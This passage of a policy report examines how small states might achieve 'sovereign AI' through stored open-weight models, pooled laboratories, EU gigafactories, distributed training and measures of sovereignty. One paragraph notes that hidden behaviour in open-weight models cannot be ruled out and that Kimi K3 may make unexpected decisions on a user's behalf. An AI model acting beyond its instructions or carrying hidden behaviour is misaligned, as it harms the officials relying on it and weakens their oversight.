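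There are some substitutes, including Amazon's Ergo, and Mozilla notes that a major American laboratory returned to open weights this summer. If training gets cheaper at the central rate estimated earlier, a middle-income state could also afford to train its own model to match today's frontier in two years, although that model would then be two years behind the frontier.

A shortage of chips could slow Chinese developers without any decision to stop. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS openly says the November rule is meant to make it harder for companies in China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips. Chinese companies had been using overseas operations to do this, and Quartz (2026) describes concerns that some had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such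 as Malaysia. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

If each new Moonshot model arrived three months behind the frontier, a country that relied on Moonshot alone would be about nine months behind just before the next release at the present pace, and fifteen months behind if releases were a year apart. This may overstate the danger, since Chinese companies can still rent up to the limit at a data centre without triggering the new control, apply for licences or use Chinese chips. Existing data centres have until February to obtain licences, so the rule's full effect is not yet visible.

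The US government could also act against the Chinese models themselves. It considered and rejected a ban this summer, according to Mozilla. A ban could not delete copies already on a foreign ministry's disks, but it could stop American cloud companies from hosting the models and deter the ministry's contractors from using them if they also do business in the United States. A state that wants protection from this risk needs its own hardware as well as its own copy of a model. It could also keep Ergo ready as a second option, though relying on it would put the state about three months further behind.

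Developers of leading open-weight models don't publish their full training data, so a government can't check what a model learned or easily rule out hidden behaviour. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear, and advises developers to set explicit limits. Customers can't inspect the training data of closed models either, but they can test the exact version of an open-weight model they run for as long as they like. A model on a machine with no outside connection can't send confidential files abroad, but its answers may still be unreliable, so officials have to limit what it may do and check its work. A government that insists on seeing the training data can choose Apertus or K2 Horizon, though both are weaker than Kimi.

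## Sharing the cost among several states

Ten countries with economies the size of Estonia's could together afford the reference run. Owning the machine and employing a team costs $270–460 million a year, so each country would pay $27–46 million, or 6 to 11 per cent of its public research budget. To keep pace with the leaders, each country's share would have to rise after two years to $110–560 million, or between a quarter of that budget and more than all of it. A group of small states could reach the threshold once, but would need larger economies among its members to stay near the frontier.

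States can share the cost of training a model, but each still needs enough chips to run it for its own population. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies.

### The plan for a joint laboratory

That article summarises a longer memo by the same group, and the OECD does not endorse it. The memo, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computing power but not enough to sustain a frontier programme alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo, whose 29 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

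One estimate puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. The accompanying chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. The total is about 1.4 million, less than a tenth of the 15 million that Epoch AI had counted worldwide by January, so the shares describe a sample of known clusters. If the 79,000 H100-equivalents in the other G7 countries were in one place and used for nothing else, they could complete about ten reference runs a year.

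The memo names no members and sets no total budget. It projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028 and the leading cluster $20.6 billion, though it includes a warning that the method is unreliable. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that the organisation have a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, run by managers who can act without waiting for consensus. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for all members or release them openly.

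### The EU's gigafactories

Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The plan has since slowed. In July 2026, EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, opened a tender for up to seven sites. According to its *Tender Specifications* (2026), four medium sites would open with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents each and later grow to 75,000, and three large sites would open with at least 40,000 each and later grow to 100,000.

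| Machine | H100-equivalents | Reference runs a year at 40% utilisation | At the 13% Reflection achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter, Germany (operating) | 24,000 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Medium gigafactory, first phase | 25,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Medium gigafactory, full size | 75,000 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Large gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 12.6 | 4.1 |
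| All seven, full size | 600,000 | 76 | 25 |

Any of these machines could complete the reference run within a year or so. Counting experiments, a finished model takes as much computing as four to ten such runs. A medium site in its first phase would need between 1.25 and just over 3 years to produce one, while a large site at full size could produce one to three a year. All seven together would have about three fifths of the computing power that Abilene alone had in November 2026.

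Governments will not control the whole of any site, because private consortia are to build and own the gigafactories, at an estimated €4–5 billion or more each. The EU and participating states will buy computing time from them. The EU will spend up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the states must at least match that. In the first phase this comes to about €200 million for a medium site over five years, roughly the cost of renting chips for a single reference run. Across all seven sites, €2 billion would pay for about ten runs in five years, or fewer in practice, because 40 to 50 per cent of the time is initially for ready-made services such as hosted models. Operators have to provide governments with a large undivided block of chips for training only "on a best-efforts basis".

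The larger second phase depends on a budget that the EU has not yet adopted. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, notes that only about €1 billion of the headline €30 billion was committed. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but in October EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids alone proves little, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. But on 5 November EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for the medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budgets (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

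Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target for opening the gigafactories. Operators have up to 18 months from signing to open them, so a gigafactory whose contract is signed in the summer of 2027 could open at the end of 2028.

### Training one model in several countries

Each member of a coalition would like some of the chips in its own territory, but ordinary training works badly over long distances. The sites would have to combine their corrections to the model at every step, according to *Agora (2026)*, a paper on training over the internet. For a model with 500 billion parameters, one set of corrections at 16 bits each takes up a terabyte. Sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second line takes 80 seconds, and the sites would have to repeat this thousands of times.

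Newer methods let each site work alone for a while and send much less. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way on 1.1 trillion tokens, with up to 20 participants contributing to each round, most with eight Nvidia B200 chips. A round had four stages:

1. Every participant started from the same model and trained it for 30 steps on different text, which took 20 minutes.
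2. It calculated how far each parameter had moved. From every block of 4,096 changes it kept the 64 largest and rounded each to 2 bits.
3. It stored what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's changes, so that small but persistent changes were not lost.
4. It downloaded the other participants' changes, averaged them all and updated its model.

The compression reduced each contribution more than 146-fold, from 288 gigabytes to about 2. The exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet, reached 82 per cent with a model a seventh of the size. These percentages are shares of time, not of peak speed. But the amount of text processed per round implies that each B200 averaged about 0.53 petaFLOPS while computing, almost the same as in SK Telecom's single cluster, so distance evidently slowed the training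 little.

The internet speeds that Lidin and colleagues report look too low. Downloading 20 contributions of 2 gigabytes in 70 seconds requires about 4.5 gigabits a second, nine times the stated limit per participant. The limit may apply to each of the eight chips. A national data centre could easily get a connection of 4.5 gigabits a second.

The model's quality is harder to judge. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored about four points lower than Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models had different training data, the comparison shows that the method works but doesn't rule out some loss of quality.

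Its developers called this the largest collaborative run of its kind when they published it in March 2026. By the formula, it took about 475 zettaFLOP, a fourteenth of what Apertus needed and less than half a per cent of the reference run. The network would probably not prevent a larger run. If four national sites trained a 500-billion-parameter model with the same compression, each would download about 41 gigabytes per round, which takes a few seconds at 100 gigabits a second. It is still unclear whether a model learns as well when thousands of chips at each site work separately between exchanges. A coalition could avoid that risk by pretraining at one large site and using the smaller ones for reinforcement learning, where most chips only generate attempts at problems.

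Most of these methods also require each site to hold the full model, as *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs (2026)* points out. Its own method lets each site train only some of a model's experts, but the largest model in its tests had 9 billion parameters. Keeping the full model at each site gives every host country an up-to-date copy of the weights. The other partners could not easily withhold the model from that country later, but a thief would have more places to steal it from.

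### Leicht's $500 billion version

Leicht thinks a coalition would need far more than a few gigafactories. Just after the June 2026 shutdown of Fable, he estimated that matching the American laboratories would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
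| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents for programming | 3 |

If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, the finished machines would be equivalent to 7.5 million H100s, half of the world's stock in January 2026. They could complete about 950 reference runs a year. Leicht wants so many because a frontier laboratory spends most of its computing power on experiments and on AI agents that help its researchers. He admits that his figures could be far off. McCandlish later disclosed that most Claude models took less than 100,000 zettaFLOP, which weakens the case for enormous single runs. But Anthropic's computing bill of nearly $10 billion in one quarter supports Leicht's view of how much a laboratory needs in total.

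The proposal's likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. The cost would be about half a per cent of the founders' combined GDP each year for four years. Estonia's proportional share would be around $230 million a year, more than half its public research budget.

Money is only one of Leicht's conditions. Members would have to make most of their contribution irrevocable, because the US government would try to win them over one at a time. The laboratory would need the structure of a private company, a senior official from each government to handle politics, and researchers hired from the leading American firms. It would also need access to foreign programming agents until it had its own. If all went well, it might release a frontier model two years after its launch. Leicht does not expect governments to agree to any of this,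 and presents the plan partly to show what full independence would require.

He also rejects a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the frontier. He thinks such a model would be useless if the US government restricted access to frontier models, and unnecessary if it didn't. If a cut-off is temporary, as it was in June, countries can use downloaded open-weight models for a tiny fraction of the price of a joint laboratory.

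### What could go wrong

Coalitions decide slowly, as the gigafactory tender shows. Leicht and Abecassis and colleagues both propose letting appointed managers run the project while governments only supervise it. That should speed up research decisions, but the latest delay came from national budgets, which governments have to approve before managers have a project to run. Committing several years' money at the start, as Leicht proposes, would address this better than a new management structure.

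Governments also tend to want their contributions spent at home. Members of ITER, the international fusion project, supply components from their own industries, and the project is many years behind schedule. The gigafactory rules allow one site per country in a joint bid and divide the EU's payments according to the number of chips at each site. But they require at least one site to reach 75,000 H100-equivalents, which limits how thinly a consortium can spread its chips. A sensible compromise would be to concentrate training and give each member its own site for inference, which it needs anyway.

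Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about talent than the evidence allows. They calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This includes people who left long ago for American companies, and being born in Canada or France is a weak reason to return. Leicht proposes paying about 150 senior researchers $5–8 million a year each and compensating new staff for the shares they gave up by leaving their old employers. He warns that new hires will bring fewer secrets as the companies divide up their research internally. Money could probably attract a good team, but only if the project also had enough chips to interest them.

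Pooling does least to answer the objection that the frontier keeps moving. Abecassis and colleagues concede that keeping up will probably require much more investment, and suggest betting on new methods and reliability instead of matching the leaders' scale. They argue that even a project that fell short would bring back researchers and produce useful data. But a government could get many of these benefits from a smaller research programme.

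Finally, a joint machine would still run on American chips. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that bidders can obtain chips, according to Quartz (2026), but the letters don't bind the US government. Leicht proposes that the states threaten to withhold what American chip production depends on, above all Dutch lithography machines. A bloc that includes the Netherlands therefore has leverage that Estonia or Singapore alone lacks. Still, Leicht calls the tactic highly risky. It would be stronger if the bloc could also withhold South Korea's memory chips, but he doubts South Korea would reliably join.

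### What a small partner receives

One way a small state can take part in the gigafactories is to host part of a site, as Estonia and Latvia would under a bid that Nokia, Telia and three other firms announced in November. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes linked sites at Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia, with a fourth to follow in Sweden. A small site qualifies for EU money only if it has a fast fibre connection to a full-scale site and does something useful for that site, such as providing backup. In the tender's example, a site with 10,000 of a project's 50,000 chips would get a fifth of the EU's payments.

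Otherwise, the state can buy time on a machine in another country. Eighteen member states, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, had signed the joint purchasing agreement by the launch, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. At current H100 rental prices, €10 million would cover a training run of DeepSeek-V3's size or more than thirty adaptations like AI Singapore's, though managed services will cost more than renting the chips alone. The state will also compete with large commercial customers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that these may include the American cloud companies that Europe wants to depend on less.

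A share of computing time lets a state train a model but does not provide one. In a joint laboratory, the choice would be between giving members votes, access to the models or the model weights. Leicht would give smaller funders guaranteed access without full voting rights, to keep decisions fast. Under the *Blueprint*, licensing rights could depend on the size of each contribution. Votes in proportion to GDP would give Estonia little influence, because its economy is about 0.2 per cent of the size of the combined economies of the EU, Canada and Australia. One vote per country would give it more, but larger funders would be unlikely to accept that for a $500 billion project.

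A copy of the model's weights is worth more to a small state than a small share of the votes or a promise of access, because the state could keep using the model if the coalition broke up or a partner withdrew its permission, as it could with a downloaded open-weight model. The copy would become outdated, so the agreement should entitle the state to every new version on release, with the right to adapt the model and run it for its own public services. The state should settle these terms before it pays, while the larger members still want its money.

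## What a state can claim to be sovereign over

Governments use "sovereign AI" to describe a state having a copy of a model's weights, a computer on its own territory, or a vote in a joint laboratory, though each protects the state against different losses. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop in June 2026, describes the concept as "politically potent but analytically ambiguous". Part of the ambiguity is older than AI, because "sovereignty" already had several meanings. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) applies four of them to AI: control over what crosses the border, authority at home, freedom from outside interference, and recognition by other states. A ministry that keeps its tax records on servers in the capital gains some control over what crosses the border, but it gains much less freedom from outside interference if an American company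 operates the servers.

*Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) traces the idea to European policy debates around 2020 and attributes its popularity to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who has promoted it since late 2023. Huang's interest is partly commercial, since a government that follows his advice will probably buy Nvidia's chips.

### Four views of sovereignty

On the strictest view, a sovereign state controls everything AI depends on, including the chips and the machines that make them. Dale finds that only China has domestic companies at every step, with Huawei designing chips, SMIC manufacturing them and SMEE building the lithography machines that print their circuits. The United States makes no complete lithography machines, but Dale counts it as sovereign in practice because it can influence ASML, the Dutch company that makes them. *Programmable Sovereignty* also describes China and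 the United States as the only states in a position to approach full control.

This definition is clear but of little use to a small state. Singapore and Rwanda don't meet it, and still wouldn't if each built an excellent public service on its own servers. China also ranks above the United States under this definition, although China's lithography machines are less advanced than ASML's.

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, treats sovereignty as a spectrum. A country has more of it the more able it is to make its own decisions about critical AI infrastructure and how to use it. The report divides AI into layers, from minerals and energy to models, skills and law, and concludes that almost no country could control them all. It instead recommends "managed interdependence", in which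 a government identifies what it depends on in each layer, spreads its purchases among suppliers and requires technical standards that let it switch suppliers.

For small states, sovereignty over AI is better described as a spectrum than as a threshold, but almost any project can then be presented as progress. Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign AI can become a cover for protectionism or leave a country with machines nobody uses. Their preference for open markets suits Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which fund both institutions, though the report states that donations did not influence its findings.

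On the third view, a state can depend on foreign suppliers but should prepare for one to withdraw. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, describes three options for each layer: control it, steer it through regulation and purchasing, or depend on someone else. Estonia, for example, might control a government server and the weights stored on it, steer the cloud market through EU rules, and depend on foreign companies for chips and the newest models. The paper also recommends that states keep enough computing power at home to run critical services if foreign access fails.

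Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They estimate that domestic inference would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapting a model to national needs less than ten million. Independent testing and skilled staff would add tens of millions a year. At $20 million, testing and staff alone would take a seventh of the research budget assumed earlier for Rwanda, so even a modest version of sovereignty is a serious expense for a poor country.

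The fourth view is that fallbacks are not enough. As Leicht explains it in *The Moonshot*, if the best models give their owners a decisive military and economic advantage, and the United States can't be relied on to share them, a state without its own frontier system is "at the mercy" of those who have one. If so, he calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". But he doubts these premises himself, and in practice he favours negotiated access.

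In *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*, the German researchers Cyron and Jitsev take a similar view without his reservations. They note that developers decide anew with each release whether to publish the weights, and they see no evidence that anyone can adapt an old model to match the next generation. They also argue that only people who have built such models can properly assess their risks, because it is so hard to tell from the finished weights how a model will behave. Their argument supports public research into training, but some of that research is possible on a smaller scale, as Switzerland's Apertus shows.

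The disagreement is mostly about how much a lead of a few months is worth. The June 2026 directive supports Leicht's second premise, that American access is unreliable. His first premise has less support, since open-weight models were only about three months behind on overall scores in December, although the gap in cybersecurity was wider. Even if a short lead did become decisive, small states couldn't afford the $500 billion remedy. For Estonia, the fourth view therefore amounts to advice to join a coalition.

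Satellite navigation is a partial precedent. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States, because Washington kept the ability to switch off GPS in a crisis. But a navigation satellite does the same job for years after launch, whereas a frontier model falls behind newer ones within months, so Europe would have to pay for its independence in AI repeatedly.

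### What the machine is for

In an earlier essay, *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht asks what governments intend to do with the computing power they buy. He describes four thresholds a national buildout might aim for. He gives no chip counts for them, but the estimates in previous sections provide examples.

| Threshold | Example | H100s | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised inference | 50,000 officials, with a second site | 960 | $30–53 million |
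| All domestic inference | 5 million people, 5% of them heavy users | 27,000 | $0.8–1.5 billion |
| Narrow training | One model of DeepSeek-V3's size in 90 days | 1,300 | $40–72 million |
| Frontier training | The reference run in 100 days, without experiments | 29,000 | $0.9–1.6 billion |

The first threshold covers work that is too confidential or too important to run abroad, such as managing a power grid, and work that needs an answer faster than a distant data centre can send one. Leicht suggests that a government first estimate this demand, then build sites that can resist spying and sabotage.

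The second threshold covers everything that people and companies in the country do with AI. It appeals because a state can stockpile oil or gas but not a model's answers, so a cut-off would do harm at once. The state can, however, store the weights and own the chips that produce those answers. Leicht nevertheless doubts that this threshold is worth the price for most countries. Domestic answers will often cost more than imported ones, so the government may have to subsidise them or oblige companies to buy them. The country would also still have to import new chips and models regularly.

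Narrow training means making specialised models from data that a state won't send abroad, such as military or medical records. It may need more or less computing power than the second threshold, depending on the models. DeepSeek-V3 is a generous example of the scale required, since the small version of Apertus that Ticino adapted for translation took less than a quarter as many operations to train. Leicht considers buying as many chips as possible a sensible start on frontier training, but only for a country that can also explain where its researchers will come from and why it would succeed where nearly everyone else has failed.

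A country could also export computing power, as a petrostate exports oil. Leicht guesses that this would take about 5 per cent of world supply, or 750,000 H100-equivalents at the January 2026 total. He thinks the United Arab Emirates might manage it.

He warns that most other plans are heading for a "No Man's Land". When he wrote the essay, they typically aimed for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years, with little provision for security, no ambitious training programme and no estimate of domestic demand. Even 100,000 H100s could complete twelve reference runs a year or serve about 18 million people at the mix of use in the table, but each purpose calls for a different design. Training needs very fast links across one large cluster, confidential work needs hardened buildings, and a public service can use older chips in several cities. A government that buys the chips before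 deciding on their purpose may have to pay for part of the machine twice.

Leicht expected surplus capacity to be hard to rent out profitably, because prices were volatile and larger operators had lower costs. This part of the warning is weaker now, because H100 rents rose during 2026 and some suppliers sold out. A state with idle chips could probably find customers today, but it would be risky to plan a decade of public spending on the assumption that the shortage will last.

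### Who supplies sovereign projects

Most government projects rely on foreign companies. When the Center for a New American Security published its index in April 2026, about 70 per cent of the projects in it had disclosed a foreign partner. By August the index showed a share of 63 per cent. American companies are involved in four fifths of the projects with foreign partners, or about half of all those tracked. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The index excludes projects by the United States and China.

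The fall since April is mainly due to new entries. The first edition covered 139 projects, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by Pablo Chavez, one of the index's authors. The latest covers 185, and about half of those added since January disclose no foreign partner. Some of these may be more independent, but others may not have chosen their suppliers yet or may not name them. CNAS finds it hard to imagine that any sovereign computing project outside China will avoid American technology entirely in the near future.

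A state may claim sovereignty over a computing system that depends on foreign companies. A French government document cites the Adastra supercomputer as part of the country's "strategic autonomy", but the part of Adastra listed in the index consists of 112 AMD chips in a system built by HPE, and both companies are American. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which is meant to keep sensitive data inside the emirate, uses Nvidia chips and is operated by Oracle.

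These two projects depend on American companies in quite different ways, although both count equally as projects with foreign partners. The French centre could keep running a machine it already has if HPE and AMD stopped dealing with France, but Abu Dhabi would lose the operator of its service if Oracle withdrew. The share of projects with foreign partners shows how widespread foreign technology is, but gives little indication of how many services would stop if those partners withdrew.

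*The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) describes an American export programme that offers to help countries build "sovereign AI" with American technology, at a time when many of them want to depend less on the United States. Such a programme could provide a country with good machines on good terms, but it could protect the country against a change in American policy only if the country could run those machines without further permission.

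### Measuring sovereignty as a share

*AI Sovereignty and National Power*, the source of several site figures used earlier, is the supplement to a paper that tries to measure sovereignty. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define it as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, a definition they take from Nvidia's website. They compare AI with air power. A country that flies foreign aircraft depends on the maker, and one that uses another country's airfield can lose access to it. Their main measure is a ratio:

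sovereignty = zettaFLOPS from sovereign sources ÷ all the zettaFLOPS the nation uses

A second ratio does the same for frontier models. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that everything comes from sovereign sources. The paper gives the ratio correctly, but the supplement inverts it.

This kind of ratio does not measure size. Suppose three countries each have ten domestically made chips as fast as an H100. The first has nothing else, the second also imports 960 H100s for its officials, and the third rents 29,000 abroad.

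| Country | Domestic chips | Other chips | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | None | 1 |
| Second | 10 | 960 imported | 0.01 |
| Third | 10 | 29,000 rented abroad | 0.0003 |

The first country gets a perfect score for computing. But if its chips have as much memory as H100s, they can hold only half of Kimi K3's weights, and they would take nearly 800 years to complete the reference run. The second country could keep 50,000 officials supplied through a cut-off, yet its score is only a hundredth of the first country's. A government could raise its score by switching off foreign machines.

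The score also depends on which chips count as sovereign. The comparison with aircraft suggests that a country has to be able to make them, in which case almost every country scores close to zero. If owning them is enough, the second country also scores 1, although a foreign government could refuse to let it buy replacements.

Clancy and Naugle call their measures "notional and qualitative only" and record size separately, as "national power". On that scale the ten-chip country would score near zero, so a reader who looked at both numbers would not mistake it for a strong country. But even together, the numbers don't show what the domestic chips are used for. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) argues that an inventory of national assets can't settle a claim of sovereignty, because the claim also depends on who decides what a system is for, which of its parts are supplied or governed from abroad,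 and whether a ministry can judge its performance without the supplier's help.

Measures of computing capacity depend on the number format used. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's public AI capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS in a year, mainly because of the Isambard-AI supercomputer. Dale reports that the machine has 5,000 Nvidia chips, so the total apparently uses the highest rating, 4 petaFLOPS per chip. At dense 16-bit precision, the machine has a capacity of about 5 exaFLOPS, or 0.005 zettaFLOPS.

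The study's baseline for training is low too. Clancy and Naugle want to track what a country needs to keep pace with frontier models, but they start from the median of 37 notable models of 2025, about 4,000 zettaFLOP. That is slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 needed and a twenty-fifth of the reference run's 100,000. The largest model in the sample took 500,000. Clancy and Naugle acknowledge that their figures may be too low and can be raised in later versions. They list one growth rate of 1.35-fold a year, based on the same medians, and another of 2.4- to 3-fold, based on hardware spending. The baseline would take more than ten years to reach the size of the reference run at the first rate, and about three at the fastest. A country that used the median as its target could believe it had kept up with the frontier when it had only matched a typical notable model.

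### Five claims and what would still fail

A more useful test of a particular claim is to ask what would stop, and when, if the supplier refused to continue. The times in the table are estimates based on the June 2026 shutdown, developers' release schedules and the server lifetimes of three to seven years used earlier to calculate costs.

| Claim | What it requires | What still fails after a refusal | After how long |
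|---|---|---|---|
| "Our data stay here" | Servers at home, an operator beyond the reach of foreign law, no remote access for suppliers | The AI service, if a foreign company runs it | Hours to days |
| "Our service survives a cut-off" | Stored weights, enough chips of its own, local staff, a tested switchover | Software fixes, extra capacity, replacement chips | Weeks for fixes, months for capacity, 3–7 years for chips |
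| "We can adapt the model" | Weights, a licence to change them, suitable data, engineers | The supply of better models to adapt | About 6 months |
| "We can replace it" | A tested substitute, or a team with data and chips to train one | The service until the substitute is ready, and some quality afterwards | Days for a tested substitute, 4 months or more for a new model |
| "We set the frontier" | The best methods and a fast-growing supply of chips | Growth of the machine | About 5 months behind after one year |

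The first claim, to sovereignty over data centres on a state's own territory, is the easiest to make and the easiest to overstate. Tanner and colleagues report that governments worry about foreign laws that can compel a provider to hand over data or cooperate, even when the servers are outside the country that passed the law. Song and colleagues are scornful of "sovereignty as a service", their term for local clouds and legal packages that look independent but tie the customer more closely to the supplier. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), however, describes domestic data centres as a partial gain in sovereignty, even when foreign firms build them. Both judgements are reasonable, because a local court can stop a company from removing the disks but has little power to make a foreign developer keep supplying the model.

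A service can survive a cut-off only if the state has prepared for one, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend practising the switchover regularly. The state also needs a second site, because a supplier can't cut off a machine at home but a neighbour's drones can still hit it. Clancy and Naugle report that on 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing outages in the region.

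The chips would probably not be the first thing to run short. Epoch AI roughly estimates that world demand grows tenfold a year. If a country's demand grew that fast, a machine with twice the capacity the country needed at the start would be full in less than four months. The government could ration the service or move simple tasks to smaller models, so the service would decline gradually instead of stopping suddenly.

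The third claim depends on who holds the adapted model. Song and colleagues suggest that countries without their own open-weight projects can gain meaningful control by fine-tuning proprietary systems. That is true while the supplier cooperates, but if the adapted version exists only on the supplier's servers, it disappears with the service. A state that has adapted downloaded weights keeps its work if the supplier withdraws, which is one reason Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models much better than relying on proprietary ones. The state would still lose the next model to build on, which at Moonshot's present pace would have arrived within about six months.

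CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino's adapted version of Apertus translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. For a fixed task with good local data, a state may do better with a weaker model that it can change.

Replacing a model is quick if the substitute is already installed and tested, but training a new one takes much longer. SK Telecom's A.X K1 took about four months in all, even though the company already had engineers and could buy its own chips. A country that began hiring after a cut-off would need far longer. Lawfare uses the term "AI latency" for a cheaper kind of readiness, in which a country maintains a national laboratory or a strong company whose staff could quickly deploy open-weight models or train a "good enough" one. The idea suits small states because the team has useful work even if no cut-off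 comes. The team still needs chips, though, and a supplier that withholds models may withhold chips too.

No small state can truthfully make the fifth claim, and even the United States depends on factories in Taiwan and lithography machines from the Netherlands. The Dutch can withhold those machines, a power that a count of zettaFLOPS wouldn't include. They don't use it entirely freely, since the ban on selling the most advanced machines to China came about under American pressure. The five months in the table come from the earlier calculation for a country whose training runs stop growing.
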